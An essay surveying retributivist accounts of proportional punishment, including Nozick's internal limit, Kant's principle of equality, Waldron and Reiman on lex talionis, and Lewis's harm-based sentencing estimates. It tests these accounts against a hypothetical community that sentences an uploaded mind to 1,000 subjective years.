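# Retributive Proportionality as a Limit on Deserved Suffering

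## Deserved punishment and the prospect of amplified sentences

Retributivism is a family of views in moral and legal philosophy on which a wrongdoer's desert at least partly justifies punishment. Desert is what a person merits, good or bad, because of what they did. A judge who reasons this way sends a murderer to prison because of the murder, whether or not the sentence deters others or improves the murderer. The main rival theories, which are consequentialist, justify punishment by its results, such as deterring crime, keeping dangerous people locked up or reforming offenders.

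Most retributivists think desert also limits punishment, so that nobody may suffer more than they deserve. Until now, the human body has set another limit. A court can impose a 500-year sentence, but the prisoner will die after a few decades. Some philosophers have begun to ask what would happen if technology removed that limit, for instance by running a prisoner's mind on a computer. The only remaining limits would then come from people's own beliefs about punishment.

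### What retributivists believe

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), revised in November 2026, Leora Dahan Katz and Alec Walen define retributive justice by three principles. First, people who culpably commit certain wrongs, above all serious crimes, morally deserve to suffer proportionate punishment. Second, it is morally right or intrinsically good for a legitimate punisher to give them that punishment, even if no further benefit follows. Third, nobody may punish people who do not deserve it, or punish beyond what is proportional to the wrong. People act culpably when they are to blame for what they do, so someone who takes another person's computer, honestly and reasonably believing it is their own, is not culpable.

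Dahan Katz and Walen illustrate the appeal of these ideas with a sentencing judge. A man has committed rape, and an illness has since left him physically unable to commit another violent crime. He has enough money to live on. The judge could send him to enjoy himself on a tropical island if he regularly reports to a prison there and poses for videos in prison clothes. The public would believe that he was suffering, so the sentence would still deter others. Many people still feel that this would be unjust, and a retributivist can explain that it is unjust because the man has not received what he deserves.

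Critics find it hard to accept that suffering could be good. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called it "moral alchemy" to combine two evils, wickedness and suffering, and get a good. Some retributivists reply that deserved suffering really is good, while others hold only that punishing the deserving is a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2020 text mentioned only intrinsic moral goodness, and the newer wording, "morally right or intrinsically good", covers both views. The ban on excess applies under both, because neither the goodness of suffering nor the duty to punish extends beyond what is deserved.

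Positive retributivists hold that desert gives a reason to punish and also forbids punishing beyond it. Negative retributivists keep the limit and drop the reason: on their view wrongdoing only permits punishment up to a certain point, and the case for using that permission has to come from elsewhere, usually from deterrence or public safety. They often explain the permission as forfeiture, the loss, through wrongdoing, of a right not to be treated in a certain way. The man on the island shows the difference. A positive retributivist has some reason to punish him harshly even though doing so would prevent nothing, while a negative retributivist has none. (Whether the negative view is coherent is a matter of dispute.)

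Punishment consists of censure, which is the blame it expresses, and hard treatment, which is the loss or suffering it imposes. A prison sentence combines them, but each can occur without the other. A court could condemn an offender in words alone, and a quarantine confines people without blaming them.

### Kinds of proportion

Nearly everyone who writes about punishment agrees that it should be proportional to the crime, but they disagree about what proportionality requires. In *Proportionality, Constraint, and Culpability*, the legal philosopher Mitchell Berman (2021) distinguishes ceiling principles, which a punishment can violate only by being too severe, from bracket principles, which it can violate by being too severe or too lenient. In *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism*, the legal scholar Ken Levy (2014) considers a sentence of twenty-five years in prison for stealing a ten-dollar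 item and one of thirty days in jail for a violent rape. A ceiling principle rules out only the first. Levy condemns both, the long sentence as an injustice to the thief and the short one as an injustice to the victim and to similar offenders who received longer sentences.

Berman rejects the natural assumption that positive retributivists need a bracket principle and negative retributivists a ceiling. He counts himself a retributivist because he thinks that giving wrongdoers what they deserve is one of the goods punishment can achieve, yet he defends a ceiling. He argues that most retributivists of his kind treat excessive punishment as a much graver fault than leniency, and that a person who cares about desert, safety and public order already has grounds to object when a sentence is too light.

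Writers also disagree about what a judgment of proportion compares. Ordinal proportionality requires only that worse crimes receive more punishment than lesser ones. Cardinal proportionality concerns how much punishment a crime deserves in absolute terms. Suppose that one country gives thieves one year in prison, kidnappers five and murderers twenty, and that another gives them ten, fifty and two hundred. Both rank the crimes in the same order, so both satisfy the ordinal standard, and the second country's scale could be judged too harsh only by a cardinal standard. To get from a ranking to actual sentences, a legislature needs an anchor, a fixed pairing of one crime with one penalty from which it can work out the rest. Berman reports that, on the orthodox view, proportionality is inherently comparative, but he argues for an absolute ceiling, though he allows that what counts as excessive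 depends partly on a society's culture and practices.

This disagreement matters a great deal for very long sentences. A penal code could include a thousand-year term and satisfy every ordinal requirement, as long as it punished lesser crimes less severely.

### Revenge and retribution

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished retribution from revenge, though critics often describe retributive punishment as a more orderly form of revenge carried out by the state. Levy quotes the passage at length. Nozick held that retribution is a response to a wrong, while revenge may be a response to any injury or slight. Avengers act because of something done to them, their father or their group, but a person who exacts retribution needs no tie to the victim. Revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution involves either no particular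 emotion or pleasure that justice is being done. Anyone who imposes retribution also accepts general principles that call for punishment in similar cases, which revenge does not require. Finally, Nozick wrote that retribution has "an internal limit" on the amount of punishment, which rises with the gravity of the offender's act, while revenge need not have a limit.

Nozick's limit on punishment is internal, meaning that it comes from the reason for punishing. A retributivist punishes because someone did a wrong of a certain seriousness. Once the offender has undergone the punishment that matches it, that reason no longer justifies more, and anyone who wants to continue must find another. An avenger who wants more can go on without inconsistency. Prison budgets, human rights treaties and the pity of guards also limit punishment, but they are external, because removing them would leave the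 reason for punishing just as strong.

Several writers have attacked Nozick's contrast between revenge and retribution. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, finds most of it convincing but rejects the claim that revenge involves pleasure. A mother whose child was murdered may kill the murderer because she cannot bear that person's continued existence, and take no pleasure in it. Rosebury also counts strictly equal retaliation as revenge. This is compatible with Nozick's claim about amounts, which was only that revenge *need* have no limit. The discussion note *Nozick's Revenge* remarks on how much importance Nozick gave to the likeness between revenge and retribution, whereas most retributivists try to distance themselves from vengeance.

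Levy goes further. He thinks that a desire for vengeance drives retributive punishment and also helps to justify it, and that nothing in Nozick's list rules this out. He may well be right about the motive. But he condemns revenge that is out of proportion to the crime, so his own account also limits punishment. For the question of how long a sentence may be, then, it matters whether the people imposing it accept an upper limit and would apply the same measure to the next offender, and it hardly matters whether they are angry.

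### Four ways to amplify a sentence

In 2013 a British court gave life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and killed. In *Enhanced punishment*, a blog post published the same day, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called the sentence "almost laughably inadequate" compared with what the couple had done. (She first described it as the most severe the law allowed, but later accepted a reader's correction that a British court can also imprison a murderer for life with no chance of parole.) She then described four ways in which technology might make such a punishment more severe.

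If doctors could halt ageing, a court could sentence a prisoner to both life imprisonment and life extension, so that a life sentence could last several hundred years. Roache pointed out in a later post that the longer sentence might not be harsher. Many American prisoners on death row appeal for life imprisonment instead, which suggests that they consider the longer punishment less severe.

Prison designers could also alter a prisoner's sense of time. Psychologists have found that time seems to pass more slowly for people who are afraid, who have taken certain drugs or whose body temperature has fallen, and Roache imagined special institutions that would use these findings to make sentences feel longer. Robot guards could allow harsher conditions. Human staff have an interest in keeping prisoners fairly content, because discontented prisoners are dangerous to manage, and Roache reasoned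 that replacing staff with robots would remove this restraint.

Her remaining scenario, which involves uploaded minds, has drawn the most philosophical interest. An uploaded mind is a person's mind copied to and run on a computer, which could in principle run faster than a brain. Such a mind could experience more than a year of life in one calendar year. A subjective year is a year as the mind experiences it. Roache wrote that a convict whose mind ran a million times faster than normal could serve 1,000 subjective years in eight and a half hours. A few more hours would allow several subjective centuries of rehabilitation, and the whole process would fit between sunrise and sunset.

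She took the figure from an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it is slightly off. A thousand years contain about 8,766,000 hours, and a millionth of that is 8.77 hours, or about eight hours and 46 minutes. At that speed a subjective year takes only 32 seconds, so the sixteen-minute error amounts to about thirty subjective years, as long as the entire minimum term that Daniel Pelka's mother and stepfather received.

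Amplified punishment is punishment that technology makes far longer or more intense than a human body and lifespan allow. Nobody can upload a mind today, and Roache doubted that philosophers would ever settle whether uploading moves a person onto a computer or only makes a copy, perhaps killing the original in the process. If it makes a copy, the copy may be punished for something it didn't do.

Roache was examining these methods, not proposing them as reforms, as she explained in *The future of punishment* (2014) after newspapers reported that she was enthusiastic about them. She said she had not decided how far she was a retributivist, but she argued that retributivists face a real problem. They want punishment to be proportional to the crime, and rules against inhumane treatment make this hard to achieve for someone who has tortured a child. A retributivist who took proportion seriously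 might therefore look to technology for penalties that are more severe without being inhumane, if such penalties exist.

The problem is sharpest for someone who holds a bracket principle, which sets a minimum as well as a maximum for deserved punishment. That person may consider thirty years for a terrible crime unjustly lenient, and technology could make a harsher sentence possible. Belief in proportionality can therefore lead people to support more severe sentences as well as limits on them.

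### A running case

In one hypothetical case, a community sincerely accepts all three retributive principles, and some of its members live as uploaded minds. One of these uploads tormented a single victim for six months of the victim's subjective time, then killed them. The community convicts the offender and proposes a punishment of 1,000 subjective years. It plans to run the offender's mind at a million times normal speed, so the sentence will end within a day.

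Few external limits constrain the punishment, since it costs little, no guard has to witness it, and the offender will not die of old age before it ends. The proposed term is 2,000 times as long as the torment, but that ratio does not settle whether the sentence is excessive, because the crime also included a killing. The killing has no duration to compare with the sentence, and the community may reply that a whole life, including everything the victim would have gone on to do, outweighs any number of months.

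To persuade the community to adopt a cap, a fixed upper limit on punishment, an outsider would need to argue from premises its members already hold. Many philosophers believe that nobody ever deserves to suffer, but this claim would give the community no reason to stop the punishment, because its members start from the conviction that some people deserve to. Reminding them that punishment must not exceed desert would not help either, since they agree and think this offender deserves 1,000 years. The question is whether a retributivist community's own beliefs forbid it to carry out this sentence.

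## An eye for an eye as a limit on punishment

One very old rule holds that a wrongdoer may suffer as much as their victim did. Legal writers call it *lex talionis*, medieval Latin for "law of retaliation". The second word goes back to *talis*, "such", in the sense that the offender will get such treatment as they gave. An outsider who wanted the community in the running case to accept a cap on suffering might hope to find one in this rule, because the crime itself determines how much the offender may suffer.

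### Babylon and the Bible

In the eighteenth century BCE the Babylonian king Hammurabi issued laws that contain an early version of the rule. Under *The Code of Hammurabi*, a nobleman who put out another nobleman's eye lost his own, and a man who knocked out an equal's teeth lost his teeth. A nobleman who injured someone of lower rank paid instead, one mina of silver for a commoner's eye and half the slave's value for a slave's eye. According to Bible Odyssey's *The Code of Hammurabi*, modern scholars do not think the code guided judges, and many see it as a proclamation by the king as guarantor of justice. The code is therefore weak evidence of what Babylonian offenders suffered.

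The Hebrew Bible gives the rule in Exodus, as "eye for eye, tooth for tooth, hand for hand, foot for foot", and again in Leviticus. In *An eye for an eye*, the Canadian judge Morris Fish (2008) argues that the rule is an early expression of restraint and proportion in punishment, not the licence for barbarity that many people now take it to be. Without such a rule, an injured family could take a life for an eye, or several lives for one, and the rule forbids both. *An Eye for an Eye* (2024), an essay on the Bible studies site TheTorah, places the rule between annihilating an enemy and passively accepting aggression. *Vengeance As Justice*, a Scholar's Stage blog post about William Ian Miller's book on the subject, describes a system that deters avengers from taking too much and also deters criminals.

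That reading fits the verses about eyes and teeth, but not all the laws around them. In *Lex Talionis*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1992) points out that the biblical codes sometimes impose much more than equality. Anyone who struck a parent was to die. A thief who killed or sold a stolen ox owed five oxen, and for a sheep he owed four. Hammurabi's laws also go beyond equality, since a son who struck his father lost his hands. The Book of Numbers rules out less than equality in one case, by forbidding payment in place of a murderer's life. So the ancient lawmakers limited retaliation for bodily injuries, mostly between equals, but they did not treat equality as a limit on punishment in general. Rabbinic interpreters later read the verses about injuries as calling for compensation in money.

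### Kant's principle of equality

Immanuel Kant tried to supply the general principle in 1797. He wrote that a court should follow a principle of equality, like the needle of a balance that leans to neither side. Under this principle, whoever inflicts an undeserved evil on another person inflicts it on himself: "if you kill him, you kill yourself." Kant thought that only this principle could fix both the kind and the amount of a punishment. He considered all other standards unsteady because they let in considerations unrelated to justice.

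Kant did not think a punishment had to copy the crime literally. In *How can punishment be justified?*, the philosopher Guus Duindam cites Kant's example of a rich nobleman who insults someone of lower rank. A fine would mean little to him, and he might decide that the insult was worth the price. Kant would have the court make him apologise in public and kiss the other person's hand, so that his pride suffers roughly as his victim's did. In Kant's view, a thief makes everyone's property insecure, so he loses the security of owning anything and must work for the state in return for his keep. Murder was the only crime for which Kant refused all substitutes. He saw no likeness between death and life, "however wretched it may be", and concluded that the murderer must die, though without any mistreatment that would degrade their humanity.

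Kant's most useful claim for a theory of limits is about when a criminal can complain of his punishment. He remarked that nobody had ever heard of a condemned murderer who complained that death was too much, and that people would laugh at one who did. Later in the same work he wrote that the only time a criminal cannot complain of injustice is when he suffers what he inflicted on others, in the spirit of the law if not to the letter. The thought is that a thief who protests at losing his property has to appeal to a principle he broke. But this answers his complaint only to the extent that his punishment matches his crime. Suppose a murderer killed his victim instantly, and his jailers torture him for ten years before they execute him. He can complain about the ten years of torture without appealing to anything he denied his victim.

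Waldron objects that the argument does not establish a duty to punish, as Kant wanted it to. If an offender has no complaint, then punishing him does him no wrong, but it does not follow that anyone must punish him. Kant believed in such a duty, and held that a people about to abandon their island and scatter across the world would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. Waldron's objection seems right, and it leaves a serious gap in Kant's theory. Equality can still serve as an upper limit on punishment, however, because that requires only that the offender regain his right to complain once the punishment exceeds the equivalent of his crime.

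### What "the same act" could mean

Waldron rebuilds the rule of an eye for an eye in several steps. He thinks that people who want to dismiss the rule misunderstand it when they ask, as they usually do, what it would require a court to do to a rapist.

He begins with the ordinary formula that the punishment should be the same act as the offence, except that the offender is no longer the one who performs it. "The same act" is ambiguous. It may mean one particular event, such as a shot fired in a certain room on a certain evening, which no court can repeat. The phrase must therefore mean an act of the same type. But each act belongs to many types. One murder might be a killing, a shooting, a shooting with an antique pistol and something that happened on a Tuesday, and a punishment could resemble it in any of these respects. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a punishment and a crime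 are the same until someone has chosen which similarities matter.

Waldron sorts the features of an offence to decide which ones the punishment should share. The punishment cannot share the offence's wrongness or unlawfulness, because "an eye for an eye" is part of a theory of when punishment is right and lawful. Features with no moral importance, such as the day of the week, are not worth reproducing. The remaining features explain why the offence was wrong, for example that one person intentionally killed another. Waldron calls these "wrong-making", and his restated rule is that a punishment should have "some or all of the characteristics that made the offense wrong".

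The next step is to decide how abstractly to describe those characteristics. If a man shoots somebody dead with a semi-automatic weapon, his act is wrong because it is a killing, and the choice of gun adds nothing to its wrongness as a killing. Waldron then considers a more abstract description. Deliberately putting someone into a permanent coma would be about as bad as murder, and for much the same reason, so perhaps killing is wrong because it ends a person's conscious direction of their own life. If so, some very restrictive form of confinement might have enough in common with murder for a state to satisfy the rule without executing anyone. But a description can also be too abstract. Waldron notes that "robbery with violence" captures what is wrong with some crimes better than "robbery" does. The right level is the one at which our best moral account explains the wrong.

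On this reading, "an eye for an eye" can be applied to rape without sexually assaulting the offender. Part of what makes rape wrong is the trauma, indignity and degradation it involves, and a punishment could inflict some of these too. Waldron adds that a society has separate reasons to keep its officials from committing such assaults, because doing so would corrupt them.

Waldron also takes up a challenge from the legal theorist Nicola Lacey, who asked what penalty the rule could set for fraud, perjury or blackmail. Fraud spreads uncertainty and deprives people of information they need to make decisions, so a court might sentence a fraudster to community service on days that a probation officer picks unpredictably and at the last minute. Perjury obstructs the courts, so a perjurer could lose access to them for a time. If blackmail is wrong because it invades privacy, a court officer might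 search the blackmailer's belongings and publish anything salacious. These penalties are strange, and Waldron admits that the perjurer's is unfamiliar, but they show that the rule can extend beyond direct physical harm.

### Kind without quantity

In a 2010 review of Waldron's article for the online journal JOTWELL, the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer observed that most people treat an eye for an eye as a crude form of commensurateness, the requirement that the severity of a punishment equal the seriousness of the crime. Kramer thinks Waldron showed that the rule requires the punishment to correspond in kind to the crime and is not a quantitative principle. Waldron himself wrote that the leading idea is "the similarity of punishment to offense, not its equality or proportionality". He added in a footnote that a defender of the rule is not committed to any scale that ranks crimes by gravity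 and penalties by severity.

Waldron's version makes the rule easier to defend but much less useful as a cap on punishment. Kant expected the rule to settle both the kind and the amount of punishment, while Waldron's version settles only the kind. A court could imprison a kidnapper for ten years or ten thousand, and either sentence would share the feature that made the kidnapping wrong. A defender might reply that the length of a captivity is part of what makes it wrong, so a punishment far longer than the crime no longer resembles it. Kramer's account allows this reply, since he holds that the punishment should accurately reflect the gravity of the crime. But gravity comes in degrees, so a court that has to match it must again compare amounts, and Waldron's version offers no method for doing so.

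### Equality as the most a wrongdoer may suffer

Seven years before Waldron's article, the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman defended a version of the rule that still requires the amounts of suffering to match, in *Justice, Civilization, and the Death Penalty* (1985). Kramer was surprised that Waldron did not mention it. Reiman's central claim is that an offender deserves suffering equal to what they imposed, and that the victim has a right to impose it. Once a state exists, that right passes to the state.

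He gives two arguments for this claim. The first, loosely based on Hegel, is that a criminal claims a standing above the victim, and doing the same thing back to the criminal restores their equality. The second, drawn from Kant, is that a rational person who treats others in a certain way implicitly authorises them to treat him the same way. Both arguments support a right to punish, but not a duty, because a victim may forgive and authorising others to do something does not compel them to do it.

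Reiman derives a range of just punishments from this. The top of the range is a punishment fully equal to the crime. Anything above it is undeserved, and he argues that undeserved punishment of the guilty is unjust for the same reasons as punishment of the innocent. A lesser penalty is still just if the people imposing it could sincerely believe that the offender deserves the full equivalent and are holding back for other moral reasons. The bottom of the range is the point below which a penalty is too light for anyone to hold that belief. A small fine for rape, for example, would trivialise what the victim suffered and so wrong the victim. In Berman's terms, this is a bracket principle with a wide bracket.

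Reiman needs the lower part of the range because he thinks full equality can be monstrous. Under the strict rule, executioners might punish a man who murdered several people in cold blood by nearly killing him and reviving him, once for every victim but one, and then killing him. A community that ran minds on computers could do this literally. Reiman grants that the man would deserve it but holds that a society should still refuse to do it. If justice always demanded the full match, a society would have to choose between being barbaric and being unjust, which he considers absurd. He thinks a suitable alternative for murder could be imprisonment for the rest of the murderer's natural life, or for most of an adult life, such as from age twenty to fifty.

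### A thief, a torturer and a perjurer

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* (2020), Alec Walen tests the literal rule on a thief who steals ten dollars. Taking ten dollars from the thief looks far too lenient. Reiman makes the penalty slightly stiffer by separating retribution from restitution. Returning the money only restores the earlier situation, so the thief must give back the ten dollars and then lose ten more. But a thief who expected to escape detection more than half the time would still expect to profit. This leniency is especially a problem if equality sets a ceiling on punishment, because a court then can't add to the sentence to deter theft, as it could if equality were only one reason among others. Kant's treatment of thieves is too harsh instead, because it reduces the thief to something like slavery, perhaps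 for life.

Walen's other case is an offender who has tortured and raped many times. A court that copied these crimes would have to torture and rape the offender repeatedly, which nearly everyone finds intolerable. This is a decisive objection to a *duty* of equal punishment, but not to Reiman's ceiling, which never requires a court to impose the maximum. The ceiling still permits a court to do anything the offender has done, so something else has to prevent the torture, whether it is pity, respect for humanity or concern for the officials who would carry it out. Equality therefore protects the petty thief very well but hardly protects the worst criminals, for whom amplified punishment would be most tempting. Reiman himself warns that strict adherence to the rule would let even the most barbaric criminals dictate how others punish.

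A punishment cannot copy a crime like perjury. Waldron suggests excluding a perjurer from the courts, but he gives the length of the exclusion only as "some specified period". The resemblance between lying to a court and losing access to one does not help to decide whether that period should be a month or forty years. Courts face the same difficulty when they impose prison for a crime that did not involve confinement, as most of the serious crimes they now deal with do not.

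### Too vague or too specific

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Russ Shafer-Landau's *The failure of retributivism* (1996), presents this difficulty as a dilemma for Waldron's version. An abstract description of what made a crime wrong leaves the rule too vague to help much, while a detailed description is likely to make the rule too specific to be plausible, at least in some cases.

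What the rule requires for murder depends on why killing is wrong. If killing is wrong because it radically disrupts an autonomous life, then a year in jail would satisfy the rule, as would a permanent coma, forty years of solitary confinement or execution. If it is wrong because it takes away the whole of a life, only execution would satisfy the rule, which becomes as rigid as Kant made it. Patrick Lenta argues in *The Lex Talionis, the Purgative Rationale, and the Death Penalty* that a retributivism that follows the rule as Kramer understands it does seem to call exclusively for the death penalty, while Waldron thinks the rule leaves room for prison.

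Waldron concedes that he has not provided a precise algorithm, but argues that the rule cannot be more definite than our understanding of the wrongs we are punishing, and that people disagree about what makes murder or rape wrong. That is fair, since any theory of punishment inherits such disagreements. But his reply does not address the problem that people who agreed completely about why a crime was wrong could still disagree by a factor of a hundred about the sentence.

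Christopher Lewis has recently revived the quantitative reading to estimate deserved prison terms. In *What do we need from an account of lex talionis?*, Christopher Bennett (2026) replies that most people who defend the rule do not understand it as strict equivalence. He compares punishment to gratitude, which should be in proportion to a favour but need not be *equal* to it. If a punishment responds to how seriously the offender wronged someone, strict equality hardly makes sense, because nobody thinks that the court should wrong the offender in return. Bennett also argues that nobody can choose among readings of the rule without first explaining why proportion matters. In his own account, punishment marks a serious wrong by temporarily withdrawing some of the respect that people normally owe one another. That would count against a sentence with no end, though not obviously against a very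 long one.

### Months of suffering and centuries of punishment

Suppose a victim suffered for months and a court proposes a sentence of centuries. Waldron's version of the rule can exclude some kinds of treatment but doesn't limit how long a punishment lasts, so any objection to the sentence's length has to rest on Reiman's version.

Reiman's version also implies that a sentence should be measured by the time the offender experiences, because the punishment is meant to make the offender undergo what the victim underwent. The community in the running example therefore can't defend its sentence by pointing out that a fast computer will finish it within a day.

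In the first variation of that case, the victim survives the six months. Reiman's ceiling would then clearly forbid the community from imposing 1,000 subjective years of similar torment. After six months the offender would have suffered what the victim suffered, so a believer in equality has no good defense of the remaining 999 and a half years, which would be as unjust as tormenting an innocent person.

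The community could justify a longer sentence if it proposed confinement without torment, but it would have to decide how many days of confinement are as bad as one day of torment. A sentence 2,000 times as long as the torment would equal the crime if one day of torment were as bad as 2,000 days of confinement, or about five and a half years. Most people would probably think that ratio too high, but some would accept it for the worst kinds of torture, and the rule provides no way to show that they are wrong.

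The community could also count more of the harm. In a footnote, Reiman allows that an offender may have to answer for the suffering of the victim's relatives and the fear of the public, which he sets aside only for simplicity. Twenty relatives who each grieved for fifty years would total a thousand years of grief, and a crime with very many victims would raise the total much further. Grief is usually milder than torture, so the community would also have to decide how much grief equals a given amount of torture. The limit on punishment stays low only if the community counts the immediate victim alone, which equality by itself does not require.

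The actual crime ended in a killing, which makes the limit harder to apply. Hegel wrote that no value is great enough to match a life, and many people feel that no number of years in prison equals a death. If that is true, the community can argue that no number of years exceeds a death either, so even a million-year sentence would fall below the limit.

Reiman's theory suggests a reply. The literal match for this crime is six months of torment followed by death. A society substitutes another penalty because it has scruples about inflicting that one, so the substitute has to be *less* severe. If the offender, fully understanding both, would beg for the literal match, the society has exceeded equality while claiming to show restraint. This test avoids converting a death into years, but it is rough because people cling to life. Bennett cites Lewis's observation that most prisoners serving life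 would not choose death instead, and both men doubt that such preferences are always a good guide to how well someone's life is going. An offender might well prefer a thousand years in a tolerable prison, with company and things to do, to six months of torment and death, but a thousand years of torment would almost certainly fail the test.

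## How much punishment a crime deserves

A court matching a punishment to a crime usually has to compare unlike things, such as a death and a number of years in prison. Some philosophers measure the crime and the punishment on a single scale of harm and use that scale to set the sentence. Others only rank crimes and penalties by severity, then tie the ranking to actual sentences at one or two points. If either method gave a definite figure for the worst crimes, the community in the running case could compare its 1,000 years with that figure.

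### Nozick's formula

Robert Nozick held that retribution has an internal limit, and in *Philosophical Explanations* he gave a formula for it. The punishment a person deserves is r × H, where H is the magnitude of the wrong or harm and r is the offender's degree of responsibility, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

Suppose an assault does 100 units of harm, and the deserved punishment equals that harm multiplied by r, the attacker's degree of responsibility from 0 to 1. An attacker who planned the assault with a clear head has an r of 1 and deserves 100 units of punishment. If he acted during a partial mental breakdown, r might be 0.4, and he would deserve 40 units. A sleepwalker who caused the same injuries would have an r of 0 and deserve no punishment.

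Since r cannot exceed 1, r × H cannot exceed H, so the formula sets a maximum as well as an amount. A court that wants to add two years to a sentence to deter other attackers cannot justify them with this formula and needs some other justification.

The formula has some awkward results. A fully responsible thief who does 10 units of harm deserves as much punishment as someone who does 100 units with a responsibility (r) of 0.1. If H means the harm that actually occurred, a gunman who shoots at someone and misses deserves nothing, so H probably has to include harm that the offender intended or risked. The largest gap is that the formula doesn't fix how many years in prison make up 100 units of punishment, or how many units a killing is worth. The community could choose a sentence of 1,000 years first, then get it from the formula by setting H at 1,000 years and r at 1.

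### From harm to years in prison

In *Unlocking Lex Talionis*, Lewis (2025) tries to supply the missing units. Lewis treats "an eye for an eye" as a limit on the severity of permissible punishment and conservatively estimates what that limit would allow in the United States. The paper was published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2026, and Bennett's reply in the same journal describes the method in some detail.

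Lewis begins with the harm associated with a type of crime, using estimates of what crimes cost as a proxy for the well-being that victims lose. He then multiplies the harm by three factors, each between 0 and 1: the risk that the offender's conduct would cause the harm, how much control the offender had, and how bad the motive was. If a man shoots at a rival with an 80 per cent chance of killing him, and scores 0.9 for control and 0.5 for motive, the seriousness of his crime is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36 per cent of the harm of a death. It makes no difference whether the bullet hits, because Lewis counts only the harm risked. A score of zero on any factor makes the product zero, so a person who killed from a morally pure motive would deserve no punishment.

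Lewis measures the severity of a punishment by how much well-being it takes from the offender. He understands well-being either as pleasure and the absence of pain or as the satisfaction of desires. A punishment is proportionate when the offender's loss equals the seriousness of the crime.

Lewis then sets the top of the scale. He calculates that forty years in an American prison is not too lenient a punishment for murder, and is if anything too severe. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that the victim would have lived another forty years. A murderer sentenced to forty years loses as much as the victim did if a year in prison contains nothing worth having. If a prison year is worth a quarter of an ordinary one, he loses only thirty years' worth of life, and a full match would take about fifty-three years in prison. Most life prisoners prefer prison to death, which is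 a problem for Lewis because it suggests that prison years have some worth, though such preferences can mislead. However, few murderers would score a full 1 for both control and motive, so most would deserve less than a full match.

Once the term for murder is set at forty years, other crimes receive terms in proportion to their seriousness. If a murder cost $10 million and a robbery $50,000 (again, invented figures), the robbery would be one two-hundredth as serious and the robber would deserve 73 days, whereas American robbers often serve years. Lewis concludes from calculations like this that the United States would have to cut the time people serve for crimes other than homicide by "an order of magnitude or more", that is, to a tenth of its present length or less.

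For the community in the running case, this standard is more demanding than Nozick's formula alone. A thousand years in conditions as bad as those in an American prison would be twenty-five times the highest penalty on Lewis's scale. The six months of torment make the crime more serious, but the sentence would fit only if they were as bad as twenty-four further murders.

The community could reply in two ways without rejecting the method. First, Lewis limits how much well-being an offender may lose, not how many years the sentence may last. If a gentler prison took half as much well-being from its inmates each year, the matching term for murder would be eighty years, and if it took one twenty-fifth as much, the term would be 1,000. Second, murder takes the rest of the victim's life. Where people can expect to live for many centuries, a killing destroys more than it does in present-day America,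 so the matching sentence is longer.

### Equivalence and its critics

Bennett, who rejects strict equivalence, thinks Lewis chose it because it can be calculated, and objects that Lewis gives no independent reason for adopting it. Lewis shows the same preference elsewhere in his method. He uses theories of well-being that allow him to compare one person's loss with another's, and leaves aside richer accounts on which a good life consists of meaningful engagement with worthwhile things. If the theories he uses were false, the calculation could still be done, but it would not measure anything that matters.

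Some of the quantities the method uses may not be numerical. People can sensibly judge that one offender had more control than another, or acted from a worse motive, but Bennett doubts that anyone can place these differences on a numerical scale. He also worries that substitutes would distort the judgments they were meant to capture. In the example of the gunman, the 0.5 for motive used to reach 36 per cent could as easily have been 0.7, which would have made the sentence two-fifths longer.

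Bennett's more basic objection is that harm is the wrong measure of wrongdoing. Some wrongs do no harm, and some risky acts could cause an amount of harm that nobody can determine. The amount of harm can also depend on people other than the offender. Bennett imagines two men who commit the same rape in different societies. The first man's victim receives good care and support, while the second man's victim faces stigma and poor services, and so suffers much more. On Lewis's account, the second man's crime is far more serious, though he did nothing worse than the first. Bennett thinks this is unsettling even for people who accept that luck may affect how much someone deserves, because the extra harm comes from other people's failures.

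If a court measured crimes by how seriously they *wronged* someone, harm of this kind would matter less. The court would also have to give up strict equivalence, since it cannot set out to wrong the offender in return. Bennett concludes that ease of calculation may not be what matters most in an account of proportion.

Lewis has a partial defence. He does not claim that his reading of an eye for an eye is the correct one, only that at least one reading gives usable and surprisingly lenient results. For that limited purpose he needs no theory of why people should punish. Bennett's response is that anyone could invent many rules that give definite results, so that definiteness alone is no reason to accept this one. He asks what Lewis could say to a reader who dismissed the shorter sentences as "soft liberal claptrap". (Bennett reads the paper as recommending its method partly because the results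 are lenient, though Lewis has told him that this was not the implication.)

If the community's members already believe that an offender should lose as much as the victim lost, an outsider can use Lewis's method to show them what their belief implies, and they cannot dismiss the results as someone else's politics. But if they think that punishment should match the gravity of the wrong in some looser sense, they can accept every number in the calculation and still deny that it measures what the offender deserves.

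### Ranking crimes and anchoring the scale

Many retributivists avoid these difficulties by giving up on equivalence. The legal scholar Andrew von Hirsch, whose work did much to revive desert as a basis for sentencing in the 1970s, focused on how punishments compare with one another. His version of ordinal proportionality has three requirements. People who commit equally serious crimes should receive equally severe punishments (parity), more serious crimes should receive more severe punishments (rank-ordering), and the gaps between punishments should reflect the gaps between crimes (spacing). If robbery is only slightly worse than burglary, a code that gives burglars one year in prison and robbers twenty satisfies rank-ordering but violates spacing.

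A legislature still has to match the ranking to specific penalties. In *Punishment and Desert* (1973), the philosopher John Kleinig described a way to do this with two anchors: the legislature pairs the least serious crime with the mildest penalty, and the most serious crime with the most severe penalty it is prepared to use. It then places all other crimes in between. If murder gets forty years and petty theft one month, for example, a crime that people judged half as serious as murder would get about twenty years.

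Von Hirsch thought that a society has considerable freedom in where it sets the anchors of its penalty scale, because convention largely settles how much blame a given penalty expresses. A year in prison may convey severe condemnation in one country but seem like a light rebuke in another where courts impose sentences of decades. He accepted that desert rules out some extreme scales, and he favoured penalties much lower than those common in the United States, but he did not think that desert could determine a single correct scale.

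According to Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, every society sets a punishment for its most egregious case, "be it the death penalty or life imprisonment or fifteen ...". Judges then need only rank offenders by blameworthiness and give each a sentence that reflects their place in the ranking. On this view, a robbery has no intrinsic connection to, say, four years in prison. If the society changes the punishment for the most egregious case, all the other sentences should change with it.

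### How far people agree

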